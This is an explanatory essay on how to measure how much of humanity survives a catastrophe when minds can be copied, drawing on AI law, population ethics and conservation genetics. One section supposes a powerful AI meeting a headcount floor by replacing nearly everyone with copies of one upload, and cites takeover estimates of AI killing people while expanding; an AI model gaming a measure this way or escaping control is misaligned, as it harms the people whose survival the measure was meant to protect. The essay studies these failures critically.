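# Diversity-weighted measures of how much of humanity survives

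## Why not simply count the survivors?

A diversity-weighted measure scores a population by the variety of its members, so each member counts for less the more it resembles the others. Biologists use such measures for genes and species. Applied to people, such a measure would estimate how much of humanity survives an event such as a war or a seizure of power by artificial intelligence (AI). Interest in it comes from the possibility of uploads, which are human minds that run on computers. Uploads do not yet exist, but software is easy to copy exactly. If minds became software, copying could keep the number of living minds steady, or increase it, while nearly everyone now alive died.

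A headcount, which counts each living mind as one, works well for biological people. Each death lowers it by one, births raise it slowly, and nobody has to judge whose survival matters more. Any weighting gives up that equal treatment, so an argument for weighting has to start from the cases where a headcount fails.

### Catastrophe as a number of deaths

Definitions of catastrophe are usually based on the number of people killed or injured, including those in recent AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), requires large AI developers to publish how they handle "catastrophic risk". The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the largest AI models will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,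 or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, has the same definition. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

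The threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and 100 or more in the RAISE Act before its amendment, according to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service. Legislators in both states were able to halve the number to fifty without specifying who counts among them. Neither law's list of definitions includes "people". New York's includes "person", but that definition also covers partnerships and corporations because it is used to identify developers. The omission does no harm as long as every possible victim is a biological human being.

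Forecasts of AI disaster count in the same way, and some have begun to address who counts. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers what would follow if AI systems seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. In that case, it puts the expected deaths at around 50% of people now alive and the chance of literal extinction at around 25%, and describes both figures as guesses. These figures depend on what the essay counts as a death. It does not count an upload if the person consents to it or would accept it on reflection. It does count an upload that the person would reject on reflection, or an alteration without informed consent that leaves an extremely different person behind. The essay also excludes any humans an AI might later simulate who have no causal descent from people now living.

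Philosophers have had a similar difficulty defining existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that destroys most of the value of humanity's future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, begins with the simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only early extinction can be the catastrophe. Second, humans might evolve into a different species, or enhanced posthumans or AI might replace them, and from an impartial point of view this need not be a disaster if the successors had the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Greaves therefore revises the definition to the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", but finds this too narrow because it leaves out collapses that stop short of extinction,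 such as a nuclear war after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level permanently. She then considers definitions based on lost value.

Suppose one person survives as a million uploaded copies. If uploads are sentient, this is not a catastrophe under the repaired definition, because the copies are intelligent, sentient and of earthly origin. A definition based on lost value has much the same problem if value means total welfare, since a million contented copies may have as much welfare as a million contented different people. Greaves allows in a footnote that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could in principle count as a catastrophe. Variety among people could be such a value, though she does not propose it.

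### Copies, forks and merges

A copy is a second instance of a mind. It becomes a fork once it has experiences that the original does not share. A merge joins two instances into one.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe how copying would affect population figures. They discuss digital minds in general, but their points also apply to uploads. With enough hardware, the number of digital minds could grow exponentially or faster until it reached some other limit, and growth that takes humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of a lifetime. Someone who deletes a digital mind can also replace it immediately with a fully formed one, whereas humans need nine months to produce a baby. If newer minds earned more on the same hardware, economic pressure could make such replacement routine.

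A headcount treats copying as a birth and merging as a death. Yet Shulman and Bostrom point out that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or a further instance of the person who served as the template, and a headcount always counts it as a new person. Merging raises a similar problem. If a million people each run one fork overnight and merge with it in the morning, the headcount rises to two million and then falls by 50%, as it would if a million people had been killed, though it isn't obvious that anyone has died.

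One could instead count the dead, as the two state laws do. This has the advantage that making new copies does not lower the death toll. But Shulman and Bostrom think that applying present software practice to digital minds could produce extremely large numbers of short lives and deaths. If every deleted copy counts as a death, then a world in which all of today's people live on and use short-lived copies of themselves to run errands has a higher death toll than any war. If deleted copies do not count as deaths, someone must decide how far a copy has to diverge from its original before deleting it does count, which already requires a judgement about similarity.

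### A floor under the headcount

These defects are tolerable in a statistic that people merely read. They matter far more in a target for an optimizer, that is, any agent that searches hard for ways to raise a given score. Suppose a very powerful AI has a single instruction about humanity: keep the number of living human minds at or above a floor *F*. Let *n* be the number of original people whom it keeps alive, each at a cost *K*, and *c* the number of copies that it runs, each at a cost *k*. The instruction requires

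*n* + *c* ≥ *F*,

and the AI, which has other uses for its resources, wants to spend as little as possible on *nK* + *ck*. If a copy costs less than an original, every original whom the AI replaces with a copy saves it *K* − *k*. The cheapest solution that keeps a living template is *n* = 1 and *c* = *F* − 1. With a floor of eight billion, the AI preserves one person and runs 7,999,999,999 copies. A stored scan would serve as the template just as well, so even the one original is optional.

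This could happen even if the AI had no wish to kill anyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, people die as a by-product of industrial expansion unless the AI has some reason to keep them alive, and the floor gives it no reason to keep any particular person. The essay's rough resource estimates also suggest that *k* would be well below *K*. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than one billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach, and keeping people only as uploads might take something like one trillionth. Keeping their bodies alive would take an amount in between. An AI that cared even slightly about people might use the resources for any of these. One that cared only about the floor would meet it with as few resources as possible, and copying a single upload would take fewer than scanning everyone else.

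Raising the floor doesn't help, because the AI can meet it by making more copies. A rule that only biological humans count would prevent this, but it would also exclude anyone who had chosen to upload. Making copies is the most obvious of several ways to game a measure of survival, that is, to raise the score without bringing about what it was meant to track.

### Weighting by difference

The natural fix is to stop counting each copy as one person. In the crudest version, each of *m* identical minds counts as 1/*m*. The AI with the floor then gains nothing by copying, because all eight billion instances together count as one person.

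The crude rule cannot handle partial resemblance, such as that between an original and a fork that has lived apart from it for ten years. Subtler measures therefore assign each pair of minds a similarity, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, or sort minds into types and use each type's share of the population. Many give the result as an effective number, which is the number of equally common, wholly distinct members that would produce the same score. A million exact copies of one person have an effective number of 1, while a million wholly distinct people have an effective number of a million.

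Candidate measures come from three fields. Population genetics has effective population size, the size at which an idealized population would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one does. Ecology has diversity indices, which turn a list of species and their abundances into one number. Information theory has measures of how much a collection contains once repetition is removed. This is roughly the length of the shortest description that would let someone rebuild the collection, so a second copy of a file adds almost nothing. None of these measures was designed to withstand a very powerful agent with a reason to inflate it.

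### Four cases and four demands

Four imaginary cases, each of which starts with a million people, give the candidates something fixed to answer to.

In the copying case, a million distinct people all survive, and someone makes a million copies of one of them. In the sample case, everyone in a population of a million distinct people dies except 1,000 chosen at random. The majority case has two types of people, where a type is a group whose members the measure treats as alike. One type has 900,000 people and the other has 100,000, and a killer murders 800,000 of the larger group. In the scrambled-copies case, only one of a million distinct people survives, as a million copies that each have some random differences, such as noise in their memories that nobody would call a personality.

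| Case | Deaths among the original million | Minds alive afterwards | Change in headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0 | 2,000,000 | +100% |
| Sample | 999,000 | 1,000 | −99.9% |
| Majority | 800,000 | 200,000 | −80% |
| Scrambled copies | 999,999 | 1,000,000 | none |

In the sample and majority cases, the headcount falls as it should, because people die and nobody replaces them. In the copying case it doubles, as if a second million people had joined the first. The scrambled-copies case is the deadliest of the four, but its headcount doesn't fall, so an optimizer maximizing headcount would choose it over the majority case, in which 199,999 more of the original people live.

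The sample and majority cases mainly test alternatives to the headcount. A random sample of a thousand people has much of the variety of the million it was drawn from, so a measure of variety might fall very little when the other 999,000 die. In the majority case, the killing leaves two groups of equal size, which a measure that rewards balance could score as an improvement.

A measure that is to stand in for the survival of humanity should meet four demands:

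1. Copies should add little. The word is "little" and not "nothing" because philosophers dispute whether a copy has some value of its own.
2. No killing should raise the score, whoever the victims are. A measure that breaks this rule gives an optimizer a reason to kill.
3. Mass death should show as a large loss. A score can obey the second demand and still drop by only a percent or two when nearly everyone dies.
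4. Meaningless differences should not count. Otherwise an optimizer can add noise to its copies and pass them off as a crowd.

The headcount meets the second demand, since removing a mind always lowers it by one. A killer who also makes copies can raise the total, but the killing itself still lowers it. The headcount fails the first and fourth demands, and it meets the third only as long as nobody replaces the lost minds with copies.

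The fourth demand is the hardest to make precise. Two scrambled copies have detectable differences, just as two strangers do. A measure has to give weight to the differences between the strangers but none to those between the copies, even when both are the same size.

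## Does a second copy of a mind count as another survivor?

The requirement that copies add little assumes that a copy is worth less than a different person. Some hold that every copy counts in full because it has its own experiences. Others hold that a copy counts for nothing while it remains identical to the original. A 2026 proposal falls between these views, with each further copy worth slightly less than the last. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how many streams of experience exist with how much each is worth.

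### Two brains in the same state

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two brains that are identical down to the last atom and go through the same states. He calls the thesis that there are two streams of experience Duplication, and the thesis that there is only one, with two physical bases, Unification. He defends Duplication mainly by drawing out what Unification would imply.

Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Under Unification the copy adds no pain, so anyone who cares only about pleasure and pain has no reason to object, which Bostrom finds hard to believe. Unification would also make torture less wrong, or not wrong at all, if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state exists somewhere else. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely, random processes somewhere produce every possible human brain state, so under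 Unification nobody could ever add any pain or pleasure to the world.

He also argues that Unification would undermine evidence from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers will be deceived and get 3.1 K, but if the true figure is 2.7 K, far more will get 2.7 K, which is why the reading is good evidence. Under Unification, each possible experience exists exactly once, however many brains have it, so correct observations would no longer outnumber deceptive ones.

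The only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find was Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps them piece by piece until all their matter has changed places. Zuboff argues that if you are one of the brains, you never move, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that two streams of experience exist throughout, and that it makes no difference to Duplication whether the brains changed places or only exchanged their matter.

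Bostrom's argument is persuasive for pain, but he deliberately leaves open how many people there are. He notes that one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once. So in the copying case, Duplication implies a million additional streams of experience, but not that a million more people have survived.

### Fractions of a mind

If copying creates a second stream of experience, that stream must begin at some point in the process. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind, assuming computers can have experiences. An engineer pictures a plane along the length of every wire, slides a thin sheet of insulation into it, and then moves the two halves apart, leaving two computers that run the same program. Picturing the plane changes nothing, because current could still flow across it to get around a blockage. Once the insulation is in, the halves work independently,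 even before they are moved apart, so the second stream must begin when the insulation goes in.

Insulation can also be partial. If it covers only some of the circuit, only fragments of the stream of experience exist twice. If it leaks at random everywhere, it is hard to say whether there are one or two computers. The same question arises for a single computer with unreliable parts that happens to run the program without error. The computer would genuinely be running the program if its parts were perfectly reliable, but the match would be a coincidence if they were purely random. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience vanishes at some exact degree of unreliability in between. He concludes that the quantity of experience can be fractional, so that a system might support 0.85 of a mind, or 1.78, although nothing would feel different from the inside.

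This is awkward for a headcount of uploads. If the headcount follows Duplication and counts identical copies of a mind separately, an engineer can double it by inserting insulation into the hardware, without adding any new thoughts.

### Copies that stay in step

The case for counting such copies as nothing, or nearly nothing, appears in the debate under Wei Dai's forum post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. In the post's thought experiment, all of humanity lives in a simulation, and 100 identical copies of that simulation run on separate machines. The copies don't communicate, but they never diverge, because they run the same program on the same inputs. The organization that maintains them is running out of money. It can keep one copy and shut down the other 99, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

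On average, one copy survives either way, so a utilitarian who adds up copies is indifferent. Wei Dai prefers to keep one for certain, from an intuition that destroying some copies costs little as long as one lives on. Let *v*(*n*) be the value of *n* identical copies. The certain option is worth *v*(1) and the gamble 0.01 × *v*(100), so the preference requires only that

*v*(100) < 100 × *v*(1).

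This preference conflicts with counting every copy in full, but it is consistent with the other 99 being worth nothing or with each being worth a little less than the one before. One commenter attributed the preference to risk aversion. Another replied that people are risk-averse about money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so anyone who is risk-averse about copies already values later copies less.

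Two examples from the comments make counting a second copy as zero look more attractive. In the first, a teleporter makes 50 copies of a traveler as a precaution and deletes 49 once the journey succeeds, which hardly seems like 49 killings. In the second, an AI can pay 10 units of value to watch a film worth 100 to it. For 1,000 units, the cinema will clone the AI ten thousand times, show every clone the same film and merge them afterwards. If each clone's enjoyment counted in full, the second ticket would be worth a million units, but a sensible AI would surely decline it.

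A critic of the post replies that Wei Dai's preference is merely self-interested, since people want to survive themselves and care less about a perfect copy. But another commenter calculates that any particular simulation has a 1% chance of surviving under both options, so someone who cares only about their own instance has no reason to prefer either. A better objection supposes that further copies are safe elsewhere. If copies in step were worth nothing, the organization could then switch off all 100 and spend the money on a good time without losing anything. The commenter who raises this possibility still thinks it worse than either original option, which makes sense only if the copies have some value.

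Giving extra copies zero value also causes problems once the copies differ. A commenter on *The Reified Referent*, an essay about the value of variety, imagines 100 identical experiences that become technically distinct when one pixel in each field of vision changes color. It would be strange if that change raised their total worth from that of one experience to that of a hundred. The scrambled-copies case has the same structure.

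In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, one participant compares three rules for counting copies that have begun to diverge. If any difference makes them separate people, trivial changes matter far too much. If a copy counts by the amount of new information needed to describe it, slight differences add little, but people resemble one another so much that only extreme eccentrics would count as complete people. The participant prefers a third rule, which caps the weight of each mind. If *D* is the distance between two minds, the second adds *D* or 1, whichever is smaller, so any two sufficiently different people count equally. This avoids the first rule's sudden jump from one person to two, but someone still has to choose the distance at which a mind counts in full.

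### The monoculture problem

*The Saturation View* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, builds a graded count into a theory of how good a world is. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the draft, which came out of joint work with Christian Tarsney. The paper begins by comparing two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two are much alike. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

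MacAskill thinks that Variety is better. Two widely accepted principles together imply the opposite:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same individuals, and everyone is at least as well off in one of them and someone is better off, that world is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose a varied world has three people with welfare 8, 9 and 10. Raising the first two to 10, while leaving their lives as different from each other as before, improves the world by Pareto. By Anonymity, the improved world is as good as a world with three copies of the third person, each with welfare 10, because both worlds have three people at 10. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world, and the argument works for any number of people.

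Any theory that considers only welfare levels implies that we should find the life that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and repeat it as often as possible. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. He responds by restricting both principles to comparisons in which the kinds of lives stay the same.

His main argument for valuing variety is an analogy with a single life. Few people offered an extremely long life would choose to repeat their best moment forever, even if they could never get bored. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's forum summary of *The Saturation View* (2026), doubts that anyone can really imagine never being bored. He argues that if the welfare figures already include the effects of monotony, a preference for variety counts those effects twice.

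The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. *The Reified Referent* makes the objection more pointed with a case of two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. It makes no difference to either of them whether they have the same pleasure or two different but equally good ones, yet on MacAskill's view it is better if the pleasures differ. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill accepts that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and points out that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond their benefit to someone.

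The objection matters less for a measure of survival. If 999,999 people die and copies of the one survivor replace them, the dead have still lost their lives, whether or not variety has value. That is enough reason not to count the copies as making up for the deaths.

### How the Saturation View works

The Saturation View applies to anything that can have a level of welfare, such as a life or a single experience. Forethought's draft favors counting experiences, partly because counting whole lives would give an advantage to people with unusual lives. The value of a world is calculated in five steps.

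1. Each experience belongs to a type, which covers its qualities but not its level of welfare.
2. A distance *d* between types places similar ones close together on a map, and a measure *μ* gives the size of each region.
3. An experience of type *t* with positive welfare *u* adds intensity at *t* and, in smaller amounts, at nearby points. At a point *s* it adds *u* × *κ*(*d*(*t*, *s*)/*R*), where *R* is its reach. The function *κ* is 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 at the edge of the reach. The sum over all good experiences is the positive intensity *I*⁺(*s*), and bad experiences produce a negative intensity *I*⁻(*s*) in the same way.
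4. A saturation function *φ* converts intensity into value. It starts at 0 and rises towards 1 without exceeding it. It is also concave, which means that each extra unit of intensity adds no more than the one before.
5. An integral adds up the results over the whole map:

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*).

The function *C* sets how much value each point can contribute when fully saturated. The sum of *C* over all points is finite, so no world can be infinitely good. Ecology's similarity-sensitive indices also start from how similar pairs of types are, but they use each type's share of the population, whereas the Saturation View uses absolute amounts of welfare.

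The draft illustrates this with a three-by-three map of cells. The eight outer cells are types with high welfare, and the central cell is a type with barely any. A high-welfare experience spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. The saturation function is *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives a value of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

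Suppose that every experience is of one type, in the middle of a side. It reaches six cells. If total welfare is *W*, each cell receives *W*/6, and the value of the world is

6 × (*W*/6)/(*W*/6 + 1) = 6*W*/(*W* + 6),

which stays below 6 however large *W* becomes. (A corner type reaches four cells and stays below 4.) If the same welfare is spread equally over the eight outer types, all nine cells receive some intensity, and the value can approach 9.

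| Total welfare | One repeated type | Eight types in equal amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |

Variety makes almost no difference when there is little welfare on the map, but its advantage grows as the cells fill up. The nine-cell grid also exaggerates how much of the map a monoculture can reach, because one type covers two thirds of it. In the full theory, a realistic map would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and each type would reach only a tiny part of it.

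### When saturation sets in

MacAskill wants the function to be nearly linear until the number of very similar experiences is large, a feature he calls soft saturation. It might take trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get more than halfway to the limit. Alternatively, the curve could stay straight for longer. For example, *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*ᵏ)^(1/*k*) with *k* = 10 is still linear to about one part in 10,000 when halfway to its limit.

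The first copies are therefore worth almost as much as the original. MacAskill contrasts this with Unification combined with simple addition, under which an exact copy adds nothing and a copy with one trivial change adds full value. On the Saturation View, both add nearly full value, which avoids the sudden jump. But even eight billion copies are far too few to approach saturation, so in a population of ordinary size the view stays very close to a headcount, provided that welfare is roughly equal.

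An obvious adjustment is to make saturation start early. The results below for the four cases assume that every life has welfare 1, that wholly distinct people don't overlap on the map, and that people of one type, or scrambled copies of one person, share a single point. In the first set of results, half of the limit is reached at 10³⁶ lives, and in the second, half is reached at a single life.

| Case | Change with late saturation | Change with early saturation |
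|---|---|---|
| Copying | almost +100% | +0.0001% |
| Sample | −99.9% | −99.9% |
| Majority | −80% | −0.0004% |
| Scrambled copies | almost none | −99.9998% |

Early saturation handles both copying cases well. But in the majority case, 800,000 murders barely change the score, because the 100,000 people left in the larger group already saturate their type. The score treats a copy the same as a person whom the map places at the same point, so the outcome depends on how finely the map separates people. MacAskill's draft treats types and distances "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want" (an axiology ranks outcomes from better to worse), and he does not claim to have discovered the map. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes the map for being fitted to its makers' moral intuitions. That may be acceptable in a philosophical theory, but anyone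 who wanted to measure survivors would have to settle the distances first.

The worth of one life also comes to depend on unrelated lives. Tobias Häberli, commenting on MacAskill's forum summary, objects that an extra victim of torture would hardly matter if enough similar torture already existed elsewhere. This is close to Bostrom's complaint about Unification. MacAskill considers this discounting of suffering the strongest argument against his view, though he thinks soft saturation confines it to astronomical numbers. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears make a related objection to a rival theory, which adds up the average welfare of each generation. They fault it for letting the value of a new life depend on intuitively irrelevant lives. A measure of survival could prevent distant strangers from affecting the result by counting only people on a fixed list, but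 those people could still lower one another's weight.

### Adding a copy and destroying one

If a thousandth copy would add little value, there is little reason to create it. That doesn't make it permissible to delete the copy once it is running, since by then it may have plans and want to carry on. MacAskill distinguishes which outcomes are better from what one ought to do, and in his replies he says the Saturation View is about creating new lives.

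People disagree about whether identical copies count as separate survivors. In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, one participant would take the gamble because the safe option makes 99 deaths certain. Each copy who chose the safe option would be agreeing to doom the others in the hope of being the one that survives. Another participant argues that someone who pushes a person into a black hole is just as responsible if he copies the victim at the last minute. In the comments on *Population ethics and the value of variety*, a reader asks whether to rescue eleven identical people or ten different ones. The eleven would argue that there is one more of them, and they probably wouldn't be troubled much by having copies.

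A score that depends only on who is alive cannot reflect any of this. If a million people make a million copies and then delete them all, they end with the same score as a million people who never made any. If an optimizer should not delete copies, it needs a separate rule against doing so.

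## What would effective population size say about survivors?

Animal breeders have long known that a herd of several hundred can carry much less genetic variety than its size suggests if it descends mostly from a handful of fathers. In 1931 the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed effective population size, which corrects the headcount based on how fast a population loses that variety. Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, recount that Wright found an effective size of only two dozen in a breed of nearly 700 horses, mainly because breeders favored a few stallions.

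Under a 2022 global biodiversity agreement, governments now report what proportion of a species' populations have an effective size above 500. Biologists generally think that an isolated population of that size can indefinitely keep its ability to evolve.

### Wright's ideal population

Most genes come in several versions, which biologists call alleles. Each person carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent, so *N* people carry 2*N* copies between them. Heterozygosity, written *H*, is the probability that two copies drawn at random from the population are different alleles. If the alleles have frequencies *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

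*H* = 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ².

Two equally common alleles give *H* = 0.5, and a single allele gives 0.

In Wright's ideal population, each generation draws its 2*N* gene copies at random from those of the generation before. By chance, some copies leave several descendants and others leave none, which is called genetic drift. Two copies in the new generation come from the same parental copy with probability 1/(2*N*), and in that case they are identical. Each generation therefore keeps a fraction 1 − 1/(2*N*) of the previous generation's heterozygosity. To find the effective size *N*ₑ of a real population, a biologist estimates how fast it loses heterozygosity and calculates which *N* would produce that rate.

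Real populations usually lose variation faster than ideal ones of the same size. Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024), in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, give the standard corrections. With *N*ₘ males and *N*f females,

*N*ₑ ≈ 4*N*ₘ*N*f/(*N*ₘ + *N*f).

A population of 99 females and one male has an effective size of 3.96, because half of the next generation's genes come from that one male. Killing 90 of the females would shrink the population by 90% but reduce its effective size by only 9%, to 3.6.

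For a population whose size changes over *t* generations, the effective size is the harmonic mean, *t*/Σ(1/*N*ᵢ). Suppose a population numbers a million for nine generations and 1,000 for one. Its average size is 900,100, but its effective size is 10/(9/1,000,000 + 1/1,000), or about 9,900, because the one small generation contributes almost all of the sum in the denominator.

Uneven family sizes have a similar effect. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* gives a hypothetical example in which one of ten parents has 50 offspring, another has 25 and the other eight have none. The effective size is 1.8. This is close to the copying case, where one person accounts for half of all the minds.

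### Humanity's effective size

The human population as a whole has an estimated effective size of around 10,000, according to *Inferring Effective Population Size and Divergence Time in the Lithuanian Population*. Geneticists infer this long-term figure from the variation in present-day DNA and the rate of mutation. It reflects the population's whole history back to its most recent common ancestor, and periods when the population was small keep it low long after numbers have recovered. It doesn't mean that there were once only 10,000 people, or that today's eight billion amount to 10,000 distinct ones.

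A single estimate of effective population size can leave out much of a population's history. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) presents evidence that the ancestors of all modern humans formed two populations, which separated about 1.5 million years ago and came together again about 300,000 years ago. The larger one, which supplied about 80% of the mixture, went through a severe bottleneck soon after the split. Estimates for recent centuries are also averages. In Estonia, according to *Differences in local population history at the finest level*, headcounts calculated from effective sizes matched historical records well overall but reproduced the sharp swings between 1500 and 1700 only very roughly.

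Biologists also estimate a contemporary effective size, which covers the last few generations. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* compared long-term and contemporary estimates in 17 cases and found no correlation. The sample is small, and contemporary methods have biases of their own. Still, anyone using effective population size to measure survival would have to choose between the two, and the choice could greatly change the result.

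Suppose all but 1,000 people, chosen at random, died tomorrow. A geneticist who estimated the long-term effective size from the DNA of the survivors' children would get about 9,995 instead of 10,000, roughly ten times the number of survivors. The contemporary effective size would fall to about 1,000 if the survivors bred like Wright's ideal population. That figure reflects the loss much better, though it would still be above the official threshold of 500. But the contemporary effective size counts people only for their reproduction, so it would not change if everyone too old to have more children died.

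### What a small remnant keeps

The long-term figure barely changes because a small random group carries nearly all of the heterozygosity of the population it came from. The table gives the share that remains after one generation and the chance that a rarer allele disappears, which is (1 − *p*)²ᴺ for an allele of frequency *p*.

| Survivors | Heterozygosity kept | Chance of losing an allele with frequency 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
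|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 96% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 50 | 99% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | almost zero | 14% | 82% |

In the sample case, 999,000 deaths reduce heterozygosity by 0.05%. This falls far short of the requirement that mass death should show as a large loss.

Counting alleles would make the loss more visible. Two survivors can carry at most four alleles of any gene. In an example from Allendorf and colleagues, a sample of 50 breeding pairs of Magellanic penguins had 45 alleles of one immune gene. Two birds would be expected to keep 75% of the heterozygosity but would lose at least 41 of the 45 alleles. In the central Baltic Sea, the number of herring fell from about 31 billion to 9 billion between 1974 and 2021. If the population settled at the lower number, its expected heterozygosity would drop only from 0.997 to 0.989, while the expected number of alleles would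 drop from about 5,500 to 1,700.

Both statistics are useful in conservation, because heterozygosity predicts how fast a population can adapt in the short run and the number of alleles limits how far it can adapt eventually. Mergeay (2024) argues in *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* that biologists likewise need both the headcount and the effective size. He treats the headcount as a count of different members and the effective size as a measure of diversity that also depends on how evenly those members reproduce.

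The number of alleles would be a poor measure of survivors, though, because every allele counts equally, however trivial the difference. If each scrambled copy carried a few random mutations in its digital genome, a million copies of one person could have more alleles than the million people they replaced.

The more serious problem is that both statistics treat each gene separately. If a fire destroyed all but a thousand random books in a library of a million, the surviving books would still contain nearly every common word, but most of the books would be lost. Similarly, a thousand survivors can carry almost all the common alleles of a million people without preserving any of the combinations of alleles that made up the other 999,000.

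### Variation within and between peoples

In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin measured how much of human genetic diversity lies within populations and how much lies between them. He used data on 17 blood groups and enzymes and sorted the populations into seven "races". On average, 85.4% of the diversity was within single populations and 6.3% was between races, according to *Diversity and its causes*. The remaining 8.3% was between populations of the same race. Many later researchers found a similar split, as *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* recounts, and "85% within populations" became a popular summary of human genetic unity. Edge, Ramachandran and Rosenberg (2022), in *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity*, call it an important response to people who misuse descriptions of human variation to support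 racism.

If the same statistic were used to measure survival, exterminating every people on Earth but one would count as a small loss, because the survivors would on average still have about 85% of humanity's diversity by Lewontin's measure. Although the finding that peoples differ little genetically is good evidence against racial hierarchies, it is no evidence that the death of a people would be a small loss.

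### Mean kinship and founder genomes

Zoo managers usually work from pedigrees. The kinship of two animals is the probability that two copies of the same gene, one drawn at random from each animal, descend from a single ancestral copy. It is 0 for unrelated animals and 0.25 for full siblings. An animal's kinship with itself is 0.5 if its parents were unrelated, since two random draws from its two copies pick the same one half the time. The population's mean kinship, *m*, is the average over all pairs, including each animal paired with itself.

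Lacy (1989), in *Analysis of founder representation in pedigrees*, introduced a way to express this as a number of animals. The founder genome equivalents of a captive population are roughly the number of wild-caught animals that would have the same genetic diversity. *Key Genetic Parameters for Population Management* gives the formula as

founder genome equivalents = 1/(2*m*).

In *Quantitative Genetics, Coancestry and Status Number*, Lindgren uses the same formula in forest tree breeding and notes that it gives the headcount when nobody is related or inbred. Two full siblings have a mean kinship of 0.375, so together they count as 1.33.

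The figures for real populations can be very low. All living Przewalski's horses, a wild species from Central Asia, descend from 12 founders. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* (Novak, Ryder and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean kinship of 0.2175 for a North American population of 121 horses, which works out at 2.3 founder genome equivalents. For 1,161 horses in reintroduced herds, the mean kinship was 0.1658, or about 3.0 founder genome equivalents.

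These managers do copy animals. Novak and colleagues used cells frozen in 1980 to clone Kuporovitch, a stallion who had died in 1998. Breeders had made little use of him, and his mean kinship with the North American horses would have been only 0.093, so his genes were scarce. The first clone was born in 2020 and a second in 2023. The second was made partly in case the first fell ill or died young, a reason for duplication that kinship figures don't include. In those figures, a clone counts as the original stallion rejoining the herd. This is correct for the herd's genes, even though cloning did not bring Kuporovitch himself back to life.

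The copying case shows what the formula does when copying gets out of hand. A copy has the same kinship with its original as the original has with itself, 0.5. Of the two million minds, about half are instances of one person, so two random draws both land on that person about a quarter of the time. Mean kinship is therefore about 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and

1/(2 × 0.125) = 4.

Founder genome equivalents fall from a million to about 4, which is absurd as a count of survivors because nobody has died. A breeder would still be right to take the fall as a warning, because if all two million mated at random, half of the next generation's genes would come from one individual.

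Livestock breeders have a possible remedy. *Key Genetic Parameters for Population Management* describes a "core set", an imaginary population that combines existing breeds in whatever proportions give the most diversity. Applied to people, this method could give the extra copies no weight, so the copying case would score a million again. The score would then describe the most diverse population that could be assembled from those alive, whatever their actual numbers.

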